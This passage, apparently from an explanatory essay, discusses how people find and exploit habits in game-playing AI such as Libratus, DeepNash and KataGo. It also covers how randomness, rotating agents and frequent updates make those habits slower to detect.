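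Libratus was therefore harder to exploit both because its strategy was designed to approximate an equilibrium, which left less to exploit, and because its repairs gave the professionals less time to use any weakness they found. The match can't show how well a fixed version of Libratus would have done. The limit hold'em program Cepheus is a cleaner test of a nearly unexploitable strategy that stays the same, although many of its opponents were amateurs.

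### Stratego

In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so bluffing and unpredictable placement matter. DeepNash, which used regularised self-play to approach an equilibrium, won 42 of 50 games against strong human players online in 2022. In 2025, a program called Ataraxos clearly beat one of the game's most successful players in a match.

These results show that programs trained mainly by self-play can beat experts in a game where hidden habits can hurt a player, but they are weaker evidence about whether people can exploit such programs. DeepNash played fifty games against several opponents, so nobody had much time to study it. If a program hid its flag in a favorite spot half the time and split the rest between two others, the earlier calculation implies that an opponent who saw the location after every game would still need about 32 games to notice.

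### Randomness, rotation and updates

Randomness makes a habit slower to detect and less rewarding to exploit. If Brockbank and Vul's bots had followed their rules only half the time, a student who had guessed the right rule would have needed about 32 rounds to confirm it, instead of a handful. The best reply would have gained only 0.25 points a round instead of 0.85. But randomness would not fix an evaluation error such as KataGo's with rings.

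Changing agents between games can make it harder for a person to learn habits that the agents don't share. If a person needs 32 games to learn one agent's habit, learning a different habit for each of five agents takes 160 games, even if the person can always tell which agent is playing. DeepMind gave MaNa a new AlphaStar agent in every game, which made learning harder in this way. But changing agents helps little when they share a weakness. Someone who had learned the ring attack could have used the same idea against both KataGo and Leela Zero.

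Updates help if they remove a weakness faster than people find another. In Go, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make one ring attack work after KataGo's extra training, but a larger ring worked on the third try. Nightly repairs, as in Libratus's match, leave people much less time to practise a counter and teach it to each other.

People can also exploit the way an opponent adapts to them. In their second experiment, Brockbank and Vul matched nearly 200 students with bots that searched for patterns in the students' moves. One bot tracked only whether a student tended to copy, beat or lose to the bot's previous move, and 22 of the 26 students who faced it won overall. Simulations suggest that they could have won by repeating a move or cycling through the moves in a fixed order, which sometimes led the bot into a losing sequence. But a bot that tracked each student's last two moves beat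 16 of its 20 opponents.
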